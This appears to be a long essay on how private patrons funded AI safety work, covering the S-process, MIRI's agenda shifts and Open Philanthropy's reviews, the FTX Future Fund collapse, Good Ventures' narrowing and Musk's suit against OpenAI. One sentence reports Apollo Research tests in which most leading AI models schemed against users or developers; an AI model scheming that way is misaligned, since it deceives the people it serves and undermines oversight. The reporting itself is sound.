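The Survival and Flourishing Fund also used the recommenders' curves to advise other donors. It simulated how the 2025 recommenders would have allocated another $5 million or $15 million. METR, which tests what AI systems can do, would have received $220,000 more in the smaller simulation and $1,210,000 more in the larger.

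For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund added separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, and expected to give $2 million to $4 million through each. The main round would have exceeded its estimate even without the money Moskovitz added.

### Comparing the four methods

| Method | Time to a decision | Breadth | Cost to applicants | Power left to the patron |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
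| Direct gift | Days or weeks | Groups the patron knows | Very low | Chooses the recipient and any conditions |
| Open call, 2015 | Under six months from Musk's commitment | 37 winners from nearly 300 applicants | High | Sets the amount and conditions |
| Staffed foundation | Several months in the 2015 case | Whatever the staff can find and investigate | Varies with how much the staff ask for | Approves or rejects recommendations |
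| S-process | Six to eight months, or as little as a week for an early grant | 89 organisations in 2025 | One application for both early and main grants | Helps choose recommenders, weighs their views and has the final say |

The 2015 call probably wasted more of applicants' time than any other way of dividing the money. If each of the roughly 260 losing applicants spent one week on a proposal, together they lost about five years of work. Some may have got new ideas from writing a proposal, or reused it elsewhere. The call also reached people whom no patron would have known to approach with a direct gift.

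The S-process reduces applicants' work partly by shifting it to the recommenders, who are also short of time. The fund requires them only to skim each eligible application. Mowshowitz spent far more than the required hours in 2024 and 2025 but still couldn't seriously investigate every promising applicant, so he relied on rules of thumb. This favours organisations that recommenders already know. A foundation with full-time staff can investigate more thoroughly, but if its staff misjudge an area, a project they reject may have no other backer there.

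Musk gave up more control over the choice of projects in 2015 than Tallinn does in the S-process. Musk set the budget and the yearly limit, and the institute and its reviewers then chose the projects. Tallinn publishes priorities that guide the whole round. Shapira (2026), in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, told applicants that the 2026 priorities included legal limits on AI training and ways to shut dangerous systems down. Tallinn also helps choose the recommenders and decides how much weight each one gets. He can refuse a grant they recommend or fund one they turned down.

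## What the money did to research agendas

Patrons can change what a field studies in three ways. They can determine which groups survive by choosing which to fund (selection), lead researchers to drop one question for another that the patrons prefer (steering), and draw in people who would otherwise have worked on something else (entry). Each tends to make the field's topics match its patrons' interests, so a match alone doesn't show which of them happened.

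| Effect | What would show it | What could be mistaken for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selection | A group lasts for years on patrons' money while qualified outsiders doubt its work | The work is better than the outsiders think and would have found other support |
| Steering | Researchers change topic after a funder states a preference, and change back when the money stops | Deep learning made different questions worth asking |
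| Entry | People with no earlier interest start after a grant and stay after it ends | AI companies were hiring, or the AI systems themselves caught people's attention |

The main rival explanations for changes in research agendas are the success of deep learning and hiring by AI companies. Deep learning overtook other methods during the 2010s, which gave safety researchers a reason to change topics regardless of who funded them. The companies developing it could offer higher salaries than charities could, and access to the systems themselves. MIRI is a good case for examining the patrons' own influence because it changed direction several times and Open Philanthropy, its largest named funder, published its doubts about MIRI's research.

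### Agent foundations

In 2013 MIRI cut back its public outreach and turned to mathematics. In its main programme, agent foundations, researchers studied how an ideal reasoning agent should decide, learn and modify itself. MIRI (2016) explained in an online question session that its researchers wanted to know how to build a safe system in principle, given unlimited computing power. They paid less attention to whether a real computer could run it.

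One of their problems was logical uncertainty, or how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. Someone who hasn't calculated the billionth digit of pi should presumably give each possible digit a probability of about 10%. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what it believes.

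In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and others at MIRI found a method for assigning probabilities to logical statements, called logical induction. It treats the probability of a statement as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. An algorithm sets the prices so that no trader using a reasonably fast program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. Some trader could exploit any lasting pattern of errors in the prices, so such patterns have to disappear over time. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use, but it showed that the problem could be solved.

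MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015. It won a grant from Musk's programme that year but depended mostly on individual donors.

### Open Philanthropy's review

In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, had advised against donating to MIRI in 2012, largely without judging its technical work. This time Open Philanthropy arranged a review of the research.

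MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months. Four dealt with logical uncertainty, including the result on logical induction, which had not yet been written up. The fifth, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, dealt with how a program can reason reliably about programs like itself. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff because it wanted to know what further hires would add.

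Open Philanthropy used four technical advisers to review MIRI's research: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them read each of the four papers. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student gave outside opinions on the papers' quality. MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep another result, which had not been written up, confidential, so only Christiano and a programme officer, Daniel Dewey, assessed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand why the research might matter. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

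Most reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The outside reviewer of the paper by Fallenstein and Kumar, however, thought that relatively few computer scientists could have written it. Together, the results seemed comparable to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor.

Most of the advisers also doubted that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for reducing the risks from AI. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

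The verdict on quality deserves more trust than the verdict on relevance. The professors who helped to judge the papers' quality had no obvious stake in the outcome. The judgement about relevance came from Open Philanthropy's own circle, and all four advisers had a competing approach. That year they were co-authors of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on making machine learning systems safe. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, credit that line of research with helping to bring AI safety into mainstream academia. But the competing approach didn't fully determine the advisers' opinions, since Christiano, who had thought about these questions longest, was the most optimistic of the four about MIRI.

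MIRI had predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed, whether or not it had made real progress. If that was right, the poor reviews are weak evidence that the research was bad. But it also meant that donors could not rely on expert opinion to tell success from failure, so they had to trust MIRI's judgement of its own work.

### Why MIRI got $500,000 anyway

Open Philanthropy thought it could justify giving MIRI anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It chose $500,000 for one year, partly to show how much it valued MIRI without suggesting a full endorsement. The amount was about what it expected to offer its better-funded academic recipients.

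Several of its reasons had little to do with the papers. It wanted to reward MIRI for being one of the few groups in the early 2000s to describe the problem of aligning an AI's values with people's. It also wanted to bring more people into the field, including some who expected the standard approaches to fail, and to compensate MIRI's senior staff for their time on the review. Finally, it thought that its verdict might be wrong and that MIRI would have more trouble than most groups getting money from traditional sources.

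MIRI (2016) announced the award as its largest grant so far and its second-largest single contribution. The largest was probably McCaleb's gift of XRP.

MIRI attributed part of the disagreement to its pessimism about machine learning. It doubted that anyone could align advanced AI without new methods based on firmer theory. Its executive director, Nate Soares, thought this was a central reason he and Christiano worked on different projects, though some of the other advisers probably gave it less weight. He found the differences hard to state exactly because many came from conflicting mathematical intuitions, which more reviews of individual papers would hardly have settled.

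### One enthusiastic reviewer

A year later, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. This came to $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the previous annual amount and fairly close to the $1.5 million a year it had originally decided against. Open Philanthropy had not planned to reassess MIRI's research in depth until 2018.

Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* gives two main reasons for its grant to MIRI. First, an unnamed machine learning researcher, who cared about AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in the field, had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction. Second, Open Philanthropy had made more grants in the area by then, so it worried less that a big grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

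Its advisers' views still left it sceptical on balance, but it had become more confident that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". As in the S-process, one person's enthusiasm could outweigh a lukewarm average opinion.

Open Philanthropy now aimed to provide about half of MIRI's budget. MIRI also passed the final target of its fundraiser that December (MIRI 2017), after cryptocurrency had made several of its donors much richer during the year. It would therefore almost certainly have survived without Open Philanthropy, but with fewer staff.

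Private donors chose to fund agent foundations research. They kept it going when most of the experts who examined it were unimpressed and it had no comparable public funding.

### Whether money led or followed MIRI's changes of direction

| Change | Money beforehand | Money afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2013: from outreach to mathematics | Thiel, Tallinn and smaller donors | McCaleb's XRP, late that year |
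| May 2016: a machine learning agenda alongside agent foundations | Individual donors, while Open Philanthropy was considering a grant | $500,000 from Open Philanthropy |
| 2018: much new research kept secret | Open Philanthropy's $3.75 million and the cryptocurrency gifts of 2017 | Another grant from Open Philanthropy in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020 |
| Late 2020 and 2021: less alignment research | Open Philanthropy's $7.7 million | The MKR tokens and a gift from Buterin in 2021 |
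| 2023: policy and public argument | Savings from 2020 and 2021 | Few new gifts until late 2025, then $10 million from Moskovitz |

Most of the money for MIRI's mathematical research came after the institute had decided to pursue it. McCaleb's gift let MIRI hire researchers sooner, but it had already changed its name and priorities.

MIRI's 2016 machine learning agenda is the most likely example of a funder steering research. Open Philanthropy's staff believed that safety research works best when it stays close to cutting-edge machine learning, and they worried that MIRI had little experience with it. They later said that impressive results from the new agenda could help justify further support. MIRI was hoping for $1.5 million a year, so it had good reason to take these views into account.

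Soares gave a different explanation. He said that MIRI had hired people with their own views, and that one of them, Jessica Taylor, was leading the new programme. Taylor thought that safety researchers shouldn't ignore such a large part of the problem, and that machine learning systems were easier to think about because they were concrete. The later evidence fits this account better than the idea that MIRI was trying to please its funder. The big 2017 grant rewarded logical induction, which belonged to the older agenda. Two of the main publications that Timelines Wiki lists for the following years, *Embedded Agency* (2018) and *Finite Factored Sets* (2021), also continued MIRI's theoretical work.

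In 2018 MIRI stopped publishing much of its research in case it helped people build dangerous AI. Outside experts could no longer review that work as they had in 2016, yet Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another large grant in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020, about twice its 2017 grant. Academic scientists would struggle to work this way because they usually need publications to win their next grant, but private patrons can fund secret research if they trust the people doing it.

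MIRI then began to cut back its alignment research just as its income peaked. In an end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) explained that alignment work, its own and others', had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster. It had started to scale back its programme in late 2020 and turned to communications and governance in 2023. MIRI gave a second reason in its newsletter, saying it had become relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to halt the most advanced AI development.

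No patron seems to have asked MIRI to take up policy work. MIRI admitted that it didn't know how many of the donors who had supported its alignment research in 2019 would also pay for policy work. It could take the risk because it was still living on earlier gifts and didn't need money that winter. When a reader complained that MIRI's update included little about what it had achieved that year, a staff member could therefore agree that it was reasonable for donors to wait to give.

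Donors were slow to fund MIRI's turn to policy. MIRI (2025) set a target of $6 million for its first fundraiser in six years. It raised $1.8 million from small donors and $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, together 57% of the target. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reported $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, about three years after the turn to policy. That is 20 times what Open Philanthropy had given on his behalf in 2016.

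The patrons' money therefore made MIRI's changes possible more often than it caused them, partly because most of the gifts were unrestricted. As a result, patrons who gave to support alignment research ended up paying for a campaign to stop the development of advanced AI.

Open Philanthropy's advisers were right about deep learning, which by 2026 had produced AI systems that could do much of a skilled programmer's work. MIRI agreed that its research had not succeeded in time but did not agree that the advisers' approach had done any better.

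### What it costs to change a scientist's direction

The US National Institutes of Health sometimes invites applications for medical research on a chosen topic. Kyle Myers, a Harvard economist, used data on who responded to estimate how much extra funding it took to attract scientists whose earlier work was further from that topic. He accounted for applicants also considering how much competition they would face.

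Moving a scientist by one standard deviation, a fairly small change of topic, required four times the funding, or about $1 million more a year, according to an early version of Myers's paper, whose summary is reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). The published version, *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020), also found high switching costs, but suggested that targeted funding might still be worth the extra cost because more productive scientists pursued those grants. Scientists responded much more to invitations close to their existing work, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions*.

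Researchers have good reason to be reluctant to change topics. In a study of millions of papers and patents, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that the further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less impact their new work had.

These findings make it unlikely that the 2015 grants from the Future of Life Institute changed many professors' research interests. The average grant was about $190,000, or $63,000 a year over three years. In Myers's early estimate, quadrupling a scientist's funding cost an extra $1 million a year, which implies an ordinary grant of about $330,000 a year. So the average AI safety grant was less than a fifth of an ordinary medical grant, without counting the extra money needed to get a scientist to change direction. Computer science research is cheaper than medical research, but probably not by enough to close that gap. The winners most likely proposed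 projects that were close to their existing interests and had some bearing on safety.

Students and self-taught researchers have less expertise to abandon than professors do, and often have no other income, so a small stipend can determine what they work on. A patron with limited money can influence a field's topics more cheaply by funding newcomers than by persuading professors to change topics.

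The Rockefeller Foundation's support for molecular biology is the classic example of a private patron shaping a science. From 1932 Warren Weaver, who directed its natural science programme, paid for physicists and chemists to apply their methods to living things. He named the field in 1938. Historians disagree about how much of its success he caused, since many of the scientists already wanted to do this work. He also tended to support people who could bring existing skills to a new subject, which Myers's results suggest is cheaper than asking them to start again.

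### Topics and money across the field

*A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), a study posted on the discussion site LessWrong, compares funding with research topics. It lists 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, including individual grants totaling $764 million, and uses keyword searches to estimate how many papers appeared on each topic.

The study confirms that the field moved away from its founders' interests. Foundations and strategy, a category that includes agent foundations, made up 67% of recorded events up to 2013 and 6% from 2024. The first figure rests on only nine events, but the direction is clear. The study suggests that abstract theory stopped convincing donors around 2020, but MIRI received its largest sums in 2020 and 2021, and the theorists lost confidence in their own progress before their patrons did.

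Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a neural network, grew with very little recorded patronage. The study counts about $1 million in grants for it, while the number of papers rose from about 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025. It calculates that the topic received 37 times as much attention as its funding would predict. That figure is too high, because some of the $84 million in recorded grants that went to no specific topic may have paid for interpretability. The study also leaves out what AI companies spent on their own research. Olah's work, much of it at OpenAI and Anthropic, helped establish the topic, so companies probably did more than patrons to spread it.

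Patrons more plausibly led research in AI governance, the study of how to regulate and control the technology. Recorded grants for governance rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $3.6 million in 2021, before ChatGPT made AI a major political subject, and reached $18.4 million in 2023. These yearly figures apparently exclude the $55 million that Open Philanthropy committed in 2019 to start a policy centre at Georgetown University. Papers on governance lagged behind the funding, as one would expect if funders helped to create the subject, though they may also have paid for policy work that never appeared in academic papers.

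The study also concludes that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, which is probably wrong. Its government entries total about $340 million across all years, including some announced budgets that officials hadn't yet spent. Coefficient Giving alone committed $519 million in 2024 and 2025, most of which the study does not count.

### Who joined the field

The Future of Life Institute hoped that its 2015 grant round would bring established academics into AI safety. The institute's *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017) says that the 37 funded teams had already published "scores of scientific papers", but doesn't say how many they would have written without the grants.

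Some winners did more work on the subject. Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016 with $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy, but he had been warning about AI before he won a grant, so the round supported his existing interest. Others took their expertise elsewhere. Francesca Rossi went on to lead IBM's work on AI ethics, and Manuela Veloso left to run AI research at JPMorgan Chase.

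No known study has tracked what happened to all 37 teams. The best test would compare the weakest funded proposals with the strongest rejected ones, since those applicants were probably similar in other ways. If the funded applicants were much more likely to be working on AI safety five years later, that would show the money had brought people into the field. The institute kept the rejected proposals confidential, which makes this comparison difficult for outsiders.

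Later funders aimed at newcomers more directly. Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program* records a $150,000 Open Philanthropy grant for stipends to programmers considering a move into AI safety. Campos and Schiff describe a much larger effort to fund courses, fellowships, internships and conferences. Many participants probably would not have found a way into the field without these programs, especially before AI companies had large safety teams.

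However, philanthropy can't explain most of the growth after 2021. The *Genealogy* counted 351 papers on AI safety that year and 2,191 in 2024. Meanwhile, Open Philanthropy's annual spending on technical safety fell from $81.7 million to between $28 million and $50 million, depending on how it is counted. Papers take time to write, so some of the later ones came from earlier grants. Even so, a sixfold increase while the main patron was spending less suggests that most of the new authors entered the field because language models had become powerful and widely available.

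### What the critics say

Campos and Schiff argue that influence over the field passed in 2015 and 2016 from MIRI's circle to people close to Open Philanthropy, particularly Karnofsky, Amodei and Christiano. This group expected AI to improve more gradually and the technical problems to be easier to solve. By 2023 Open Philanthropy had given the field about $330 million, which let it express its views through research groups, training programmes and conferences. Success was hard to measure because nobody can observe a catastrophe that didn't happen. Campos and Schiff point out that funders therefore had to rely on indirect signs of progress, and that they chose those signs based on what they already believed about AI.

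AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, cites a similar sum, $336 million from Open Philanthropy, as evidence that an extinction scenario is diverting resources. It says all of this money goes to alignment research, but the amount is so close to Campos and Schiff's total for the whole field that it very likely includes policy and training.

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and co-authors examine four activities through which the field produces its ideas: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They conclude that recruitment and research reinforce each other. A student might join a university club, read the recommended books, take a job at an AI company and then post research on the same forums that first attracted them. Money from patrons such as Sam Bankman-Fried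 of FTX strengthened the whole cycle.

This is a plausible account of how people entered the field, and it explains how a few grants for clubs and websites could influence the field for years. It is weaker evidence that funders steered research, because a description of one community can't show what its members would have studied otherwise, and many sciences also recruit students through clubs, courses and mentors. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes the narrower point that the field built its own institutions outside academia and may have lost some of academia's strengths. MIRI's experience supports this. By 2016 it had been doing technical research full-time for about three years, but Open Philanthropy still had trouble finding anyone clearly qualified to review that research.

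Members of this community now work in AI companies and advise governments, as Ahmed and co-authors observe. This weakens one reply to their paper, that those companies and governments later took up the same questions without needing a patron's money. Experiments support the reply somewhat better. By the end of 2024, Apollo Research had found that five of six leading AI models would scheme against their users or developers in some tests. People from the same community designed many of these experiments, but anyone with access to the models can repeat them.

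The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres criticise the funders' beliefs. In a 2024 paper they group seven movements, including transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that influencing the distant future is a moral priority). They trace these movements to eugenics and argue that a shared dream of a technological utopia drives both the race to build AGI and much of the research on its dangers. They would prefer engineers to build systems for specific tasks, because people can test such systems properly.

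Critics of these patrons are partly right about the history. The Singularity Institute did begin as an attempt to build a superintelligence, and several of its patrons hoped for great things from one. But the patrons did not have a common purpose or plan, and Thiel and Tallinn did not even agree on whether technology should move faster. Still, patrons who fear AGI and patrons who want to build it agree that it is the most important subject, so their differences don't refute the charge that they all directed attention to AGI and away from the harm that existing systems were doing to people.

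Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* introduces the journal issue that included the work by Ahmed and co-authors. The issue's editors go further, claiming that the wealth and ideology of a small group of industrialists limit what computer scientists can say in their own mainstream publications. This fits the early history of AI safety poorly, because in the 2000s and early 2010s the patrons' money could not get the subject into mainstream computer science, where most researchers ignored it. The claim is more plausible for the 2020s, when AI companies employed many of the leading researchers and controlled the systems that others wanted to study.

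After FTX collapsed in 2022, some effective altruists, many of whom depended on grants, complained that too few people made the important decisions. They also said that funders who looked for "value-aligned" applicants really wanted people who accepted a whole package of views.

Open Philanthropy's explanations give this complaint some support. It listed MIRI's agreement with its values, particularly on effective altruism, among its reasons for the 2016 grant, and mentioned it again in 2017. A funder can defend this, since a recipient who shares its aims needs less supervision. But applicants who read those explanations would learn that agreement helps, and some might keep their doubts to themselves. This influence would be almost impossible to detect, because researchers would never write the proposals they expected the funder to dislike.

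In the early years, AI safety research relied on technology founders because hardly anyone else was paying for it. That became a weaker justification as the sums grew, and when Good Ventures later withdrew from some causes, groups that had relied on it had to look for other donors. Having several patrons who disagree gives the field better protection against one funder's misjudgments. Garrabrant found logical induction, a result Open Philanthropy's reviewer later admired, while MIRI was funded mostly by individuals and before Open Philanthropy had given it anything. If Open Philanthropy's advisers had controlled all the money in the field, he might not have had the job that led to it.

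## When patrons failed, left or went to court

AI safety organisations have lost patrons in four ways. Peter Thiel turned against the work he had paid for, Sam Bankman-Fried lost his fortune within days, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna stopped funding some subjects, and Elon Musk left OpenAI and later sued it. The harm to recipients varied widely and had little to do with how bitter the parting was.

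### Thiel's change of mind

Thiel gave his side of the story in January 2023 at the Oxford Union, a student debating society. The blog post *Peter Thiel’s second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023) includes a transcript. Thiel recalled that around 2003 people still talked about AI in mostly hopeful terms, though they thought a machine as smart as any person would be somewhat dangerous and its makers would have to work hard to keep it friendly. He recalled that the Singularity Institute "pushed a sort of accelerationist utopian technology".

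By 2015 he was back in touch with people from those years, and they no longer seemed to be pushing AI as fast. He said the group had become "some kind of escapist Burning Man camp" and had gone from wanting to surpass human limits to being "Luddite". He thought an April 2022 post by Yudkowsky confirmed this. In it Yudkowsky announced a strategy called "Death with Dignity", arguing that humanity would not solve the alignment problem and could at best fail with a little more dignity.

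Thiel described the institute's stated aim correctly but got the dates wrong. When he began giving in 2005, its official mission was still to create a self-improving AI, and a donor who read only that part could reasonably have believed he was funding faster progress. But the mission specified a "Friendly" AI, and Yudkowsky had turned against his early plans three years before. By 2012, Karnofsky suspected that Thiel and the institute disagreed.

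MIRI's proposed remedy changed later. While Thiel was giving, it still hoped to build a safe AI itself, but from 2023 it argued publicly that nobody should build one for now. A donor who wanted faster progress had good reason to dislike the change, though there is no sign that anyone had misled him.

Thiel's own position also hardened over time. *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024) reproduces his discussion of AI on Joe Rogan's podcast in August 2024. He said he disliked effective altruists and "luddites" but thought they were "winning the arguments". He expected governments to slow AI down as they had slowed drug development, and he thought worldwide control of computing power sounded even worse than a reckless race between companies. But he also said that if AI was going to send people to the glue factory like horses, he would probably want to become a luddite too.

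A year later, Thiel was harsher. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer* quotes a recording, obtained by the Washington Post, of a closed lecture he gave about the Antichrist on 15 September 2025. Thiel said that people in the 17th or 18th century would have imagined the Antichrist as an evil scientist. In the 21st century it would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", someone "like Greta or Eliezer", meaning the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky was then promoting his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and calling for an international treaty to stop the race to superintelligence. Thiel's description doesn't fit him very well, because he wanted to halt one technology rather than all science.

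MIRI lost little when Thiel left. He seems to have quietly stopped giving long before he said any of this in public. MIRI credited him with the same total in 2026 as in 2021, and the person who posted the Rogan transcript believed Thiel had been largely absent from these circles for about a decade. By then Tallinn, McCaleb and Open Philanthropy had given MIRI far more than he ever did.

He had no obligation to keep giving, and if he stopped, MIRI could rely only on its other donors. They would not have been enough in 2010, when his money could have paid the salaries of the entire full-time staff.

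### The FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried, who made his fortune from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was the main funder of the FTX Future Fund. The fund opened in February 2022 to support work that might improve humanity's long-term prospects. By the end of June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. The table shows how much of this the fund classified as AI work.

| Route | AI grants | AI money | All grants | All money |
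| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regranting | 60 | $11 million | 168 | $31 million |
| Open call | 15 | $5 million | 69 | $27 million |
| Chosen by staff | 1 | $5 million | 25 | $73 million |
| Total, as the fund rounded it | 76 | $20 million | 262 | $132 million |

At that pace, the fund would have given about $60 million a year to AI work, probably making it the second-largest funder, after Open Philanthropy. It also gave $34 million to groups promoting effective altruism, some of which steered people into AI safety careers.

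The fund reached people whom older funders had missed. It gave more than 100 regrantors budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars, and usually approved their choices within 72 hours. Of the 168 grants they made, 110 were for less than $50,000. Many of these presumably went to individuals, some of whom probably had no other income.

The FTX Future Fund collapsed within a week. Its staff resigned together on 10 November 2022. In an open letter quoted in Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022), they wrote that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from customers to cover losses at his hedge fund, Alameda Research, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

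People still waiting for money they had been promised had very little protection. A promise of a gift is often hard to enforce even when the donor is rich, and here any claim would have competed with claims from customers who had lost their savings.

Those who had already received grants risked having to repay them, even if they had spent the money. Under American law, the managers of a bankrupt company can often recover payments it made while it was insolvent or defrauding people. Someone who sold the company goods at a fair price in good faith has a defence, but a charity usually has a weaker one because it gave nothing of equal value in return. Some recipients were trying to return their grants before anyone could order them to, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Reuters report (ABI, 2023).

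In October 2023 FTX's new managers went to court for information about $6.5 million that the Center for AI Safety had received, as PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* reported. Effective Ventures US, a charity that housed several effective altruism projects, proposed to settle by repaying all $22.5 million it had received from FTX in 2022. It told supporters that it had already secured the money and that none of its projects would have to contribute more. A small research group without wealthy supporters probably could not have done the same.

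A demand to return a gift can leave a charity worse off than if it had never received the money. If a group gets $500,000, spends $300,000 of it on new staff and then has to return the full amount, it must find $300,000 somewhere else.

Tallinn did the most to fill the gap FTX left, at least among funders with published totals. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants more than doubled in 2023, and the increase was larger than all the AI grants FTX had made in its first four months. But this money covered every cause the fund supports, and the fund's own recommenders chose the recipients, so a large part of it probably went to people FTX had not funded. Open Philanthropy was better able to replace FTX's funding, but it spent less on technical safety in 2024 than in 2021.

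Moskovitz later wrote that FTX's arrival had felt like the beginning of a field with many funders. After FTX collapsed, he became preoccupied with how few funders there were.

### Good Ventures narrows its giving

In 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, announced that it would stop funding a handful of subjects and, for the time being, take on no new ones. Those subjects made up less than 5% of its annual giving, or less than $29 million a year based on the $575 million of Open Philanthropy's recommendations it funded in 2023. It planned to keep increasing its total giving, and AI safety as a whole remained one of its main causes.

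The announcement did not list the subjects. One was digital minds, the study of whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally. People familiar with the grants said others included the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, also lost access to Good Ventures' money, although much of its work served AI safety researchers.

Good Ventures said it wanted to concentrate on fewer strategies that its leaders believed in and had time to engage with. Moskovitz was franker in a long public exchange with critics. He said he was not short of money, but every grant also took his attention, energy and political influence, caused him stress, and made him feel responsible for what recipients did with the money. He had first tried to weed out individual grants, but could not tell at the time which ones he would regret. He no longer trusted Open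 Philanthropy's judgement enough to follow it by default, because he had disagreed with the results too often. He said he would rather leave some good undone than continue that way.

This was an unusual use of a patron's power. Even donors who almost never reject their professional staff's recommendations can decide which subjects the staff may consider. Excluding a subject, unlike rejecting a proposal, leaves applicants no way to get funding by submitting a better one.

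In the fullest reply, Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, argued that the policy was closer to a blacklist than to a narrowing of priorities, because it excluded groups for certain methods, associations or conclusions even when they shared Moskovitz's aims. Moskovitz largely accepted this, saying he had needed broad rules because finer ones had failed. He objected when people described his motive as fear of bad publicity, which he considered only one of several problems.

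They disagreed more deeply about what attracts donors. Habryka argued that strange questions about digital minds or the very distant future had attracted Buterin, McCaleb and Tallinn, and that abandoning those questions would drive away money and talent. Moskovitz believed that the community's tolerance of fringe opinions put other funders off. The known cases support Habryka's view, since Tallinn came to the field through Yudkowsky's essays and McCaleb was already a fan of MIRI's research when he first gave to it. But nobody can count the funders who may have stayed away for the reason Moskovitz gave.

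Habryka also complained that Open Philanthropy's staff had discouraged him from working on the Survival and Flourishing Fund and on Lightspeed Grants, a programme meant to help more donors give money away. By his account, they took six months to tell Lightcone that they would fund only LessWrong, and he then largely gave up on Lightspeed. If he is right, the largest funder helped keep its recipients dependent on it. Moskovitz said he too wanted more funders, regretted the lost time and accepted much of the responsibility.

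Researchers outside the closed subjects who hoped for Open Philanthropy's money also had reason to worry that unpopular associations might lose them a grant. Moskovitz acknowledged that his decision appeared to be having a chilling effect, which he said he had not intended and would try to reduce.

The affected groups learned of the decision before the public did. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, apologised to them for the unpleasant surprise and called heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk. Advance notice was their main protection, because Good Ventures had never promised to renew their grants.

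By October 2025 Good Ventures had partly reversed itself. It was again willing to fund work on digital minds, and would consider more proposals on right-of-centre AI policy and on humanity's long-term future. This came too late for a small group that had closed or lost its staff in the meantime. Lightcone had survived with help from Tallinn and others.

The episode also pushed Open Philanthropy to look for other donors sooner than it had planned. Its annual review, *Open Philanthropy our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025*, gives another reason, which is that Good Ventures was approaching the spending rate needed for Moskovitz and Tuna to give away their fortune in their lifetimes, so new causes would increasingly need money from other donors.

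### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk went to court over much the same grievance that Thiel made speeches about: an organisation had changed after taking his money.

Musk relied on the law of charitable trusts. A donor who makes an ordinary gift to a charity usually can't take it back or redirect it if the charity later disappoints them. In a charitable trust, the recipient holds the money for a particular charitable purpose, and breaks the law by using it for another purpose or for private profit. But it is hard to prove that both sides meant to create such an obligation. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) explained that Musk had to show that his communications with Sam Altman and Greg Brockman while they were setting up OpenAI had established a trust. He then had to show that Altman and Brockman broke it by restructuring OpenAI so that its nonprofit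 board no longer had sole control of the business.

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, separate from the $10 million he committed to research grants in 2015. By 2017 the founders were convinced they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers, according to Michigan Public (2026). Musk wanted control of it. In early 2018 he proposed either taking a majority stake or folding OpenAI into his car company, Tesla, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). The other founders refused, and he left the board. OpenAI set up the for-profit arm in 2019, and Musk founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023.

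OpenAI also lost a patron when Musk left. Altman testified that Musk had "abandoned us" and put the company in a very difficult position (AP, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The founders had already decided to seek investors before he left, but his exit probably made OpenAI's commercial turn harder to avoid, because the company had to replace a very rich donor while its costs were rising.

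Musk first sued in February 2024. On 5 August he filed the case that eventually went to trial. He accused Altman and Brockman of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and accused Microsoft, an OpenAI investor, of helping them. An expert witness for Musk attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, about 3,500 times what he gave. Musk wanted the money to go to OpenAI's nonprofit arm. He also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and undo the restructuring.

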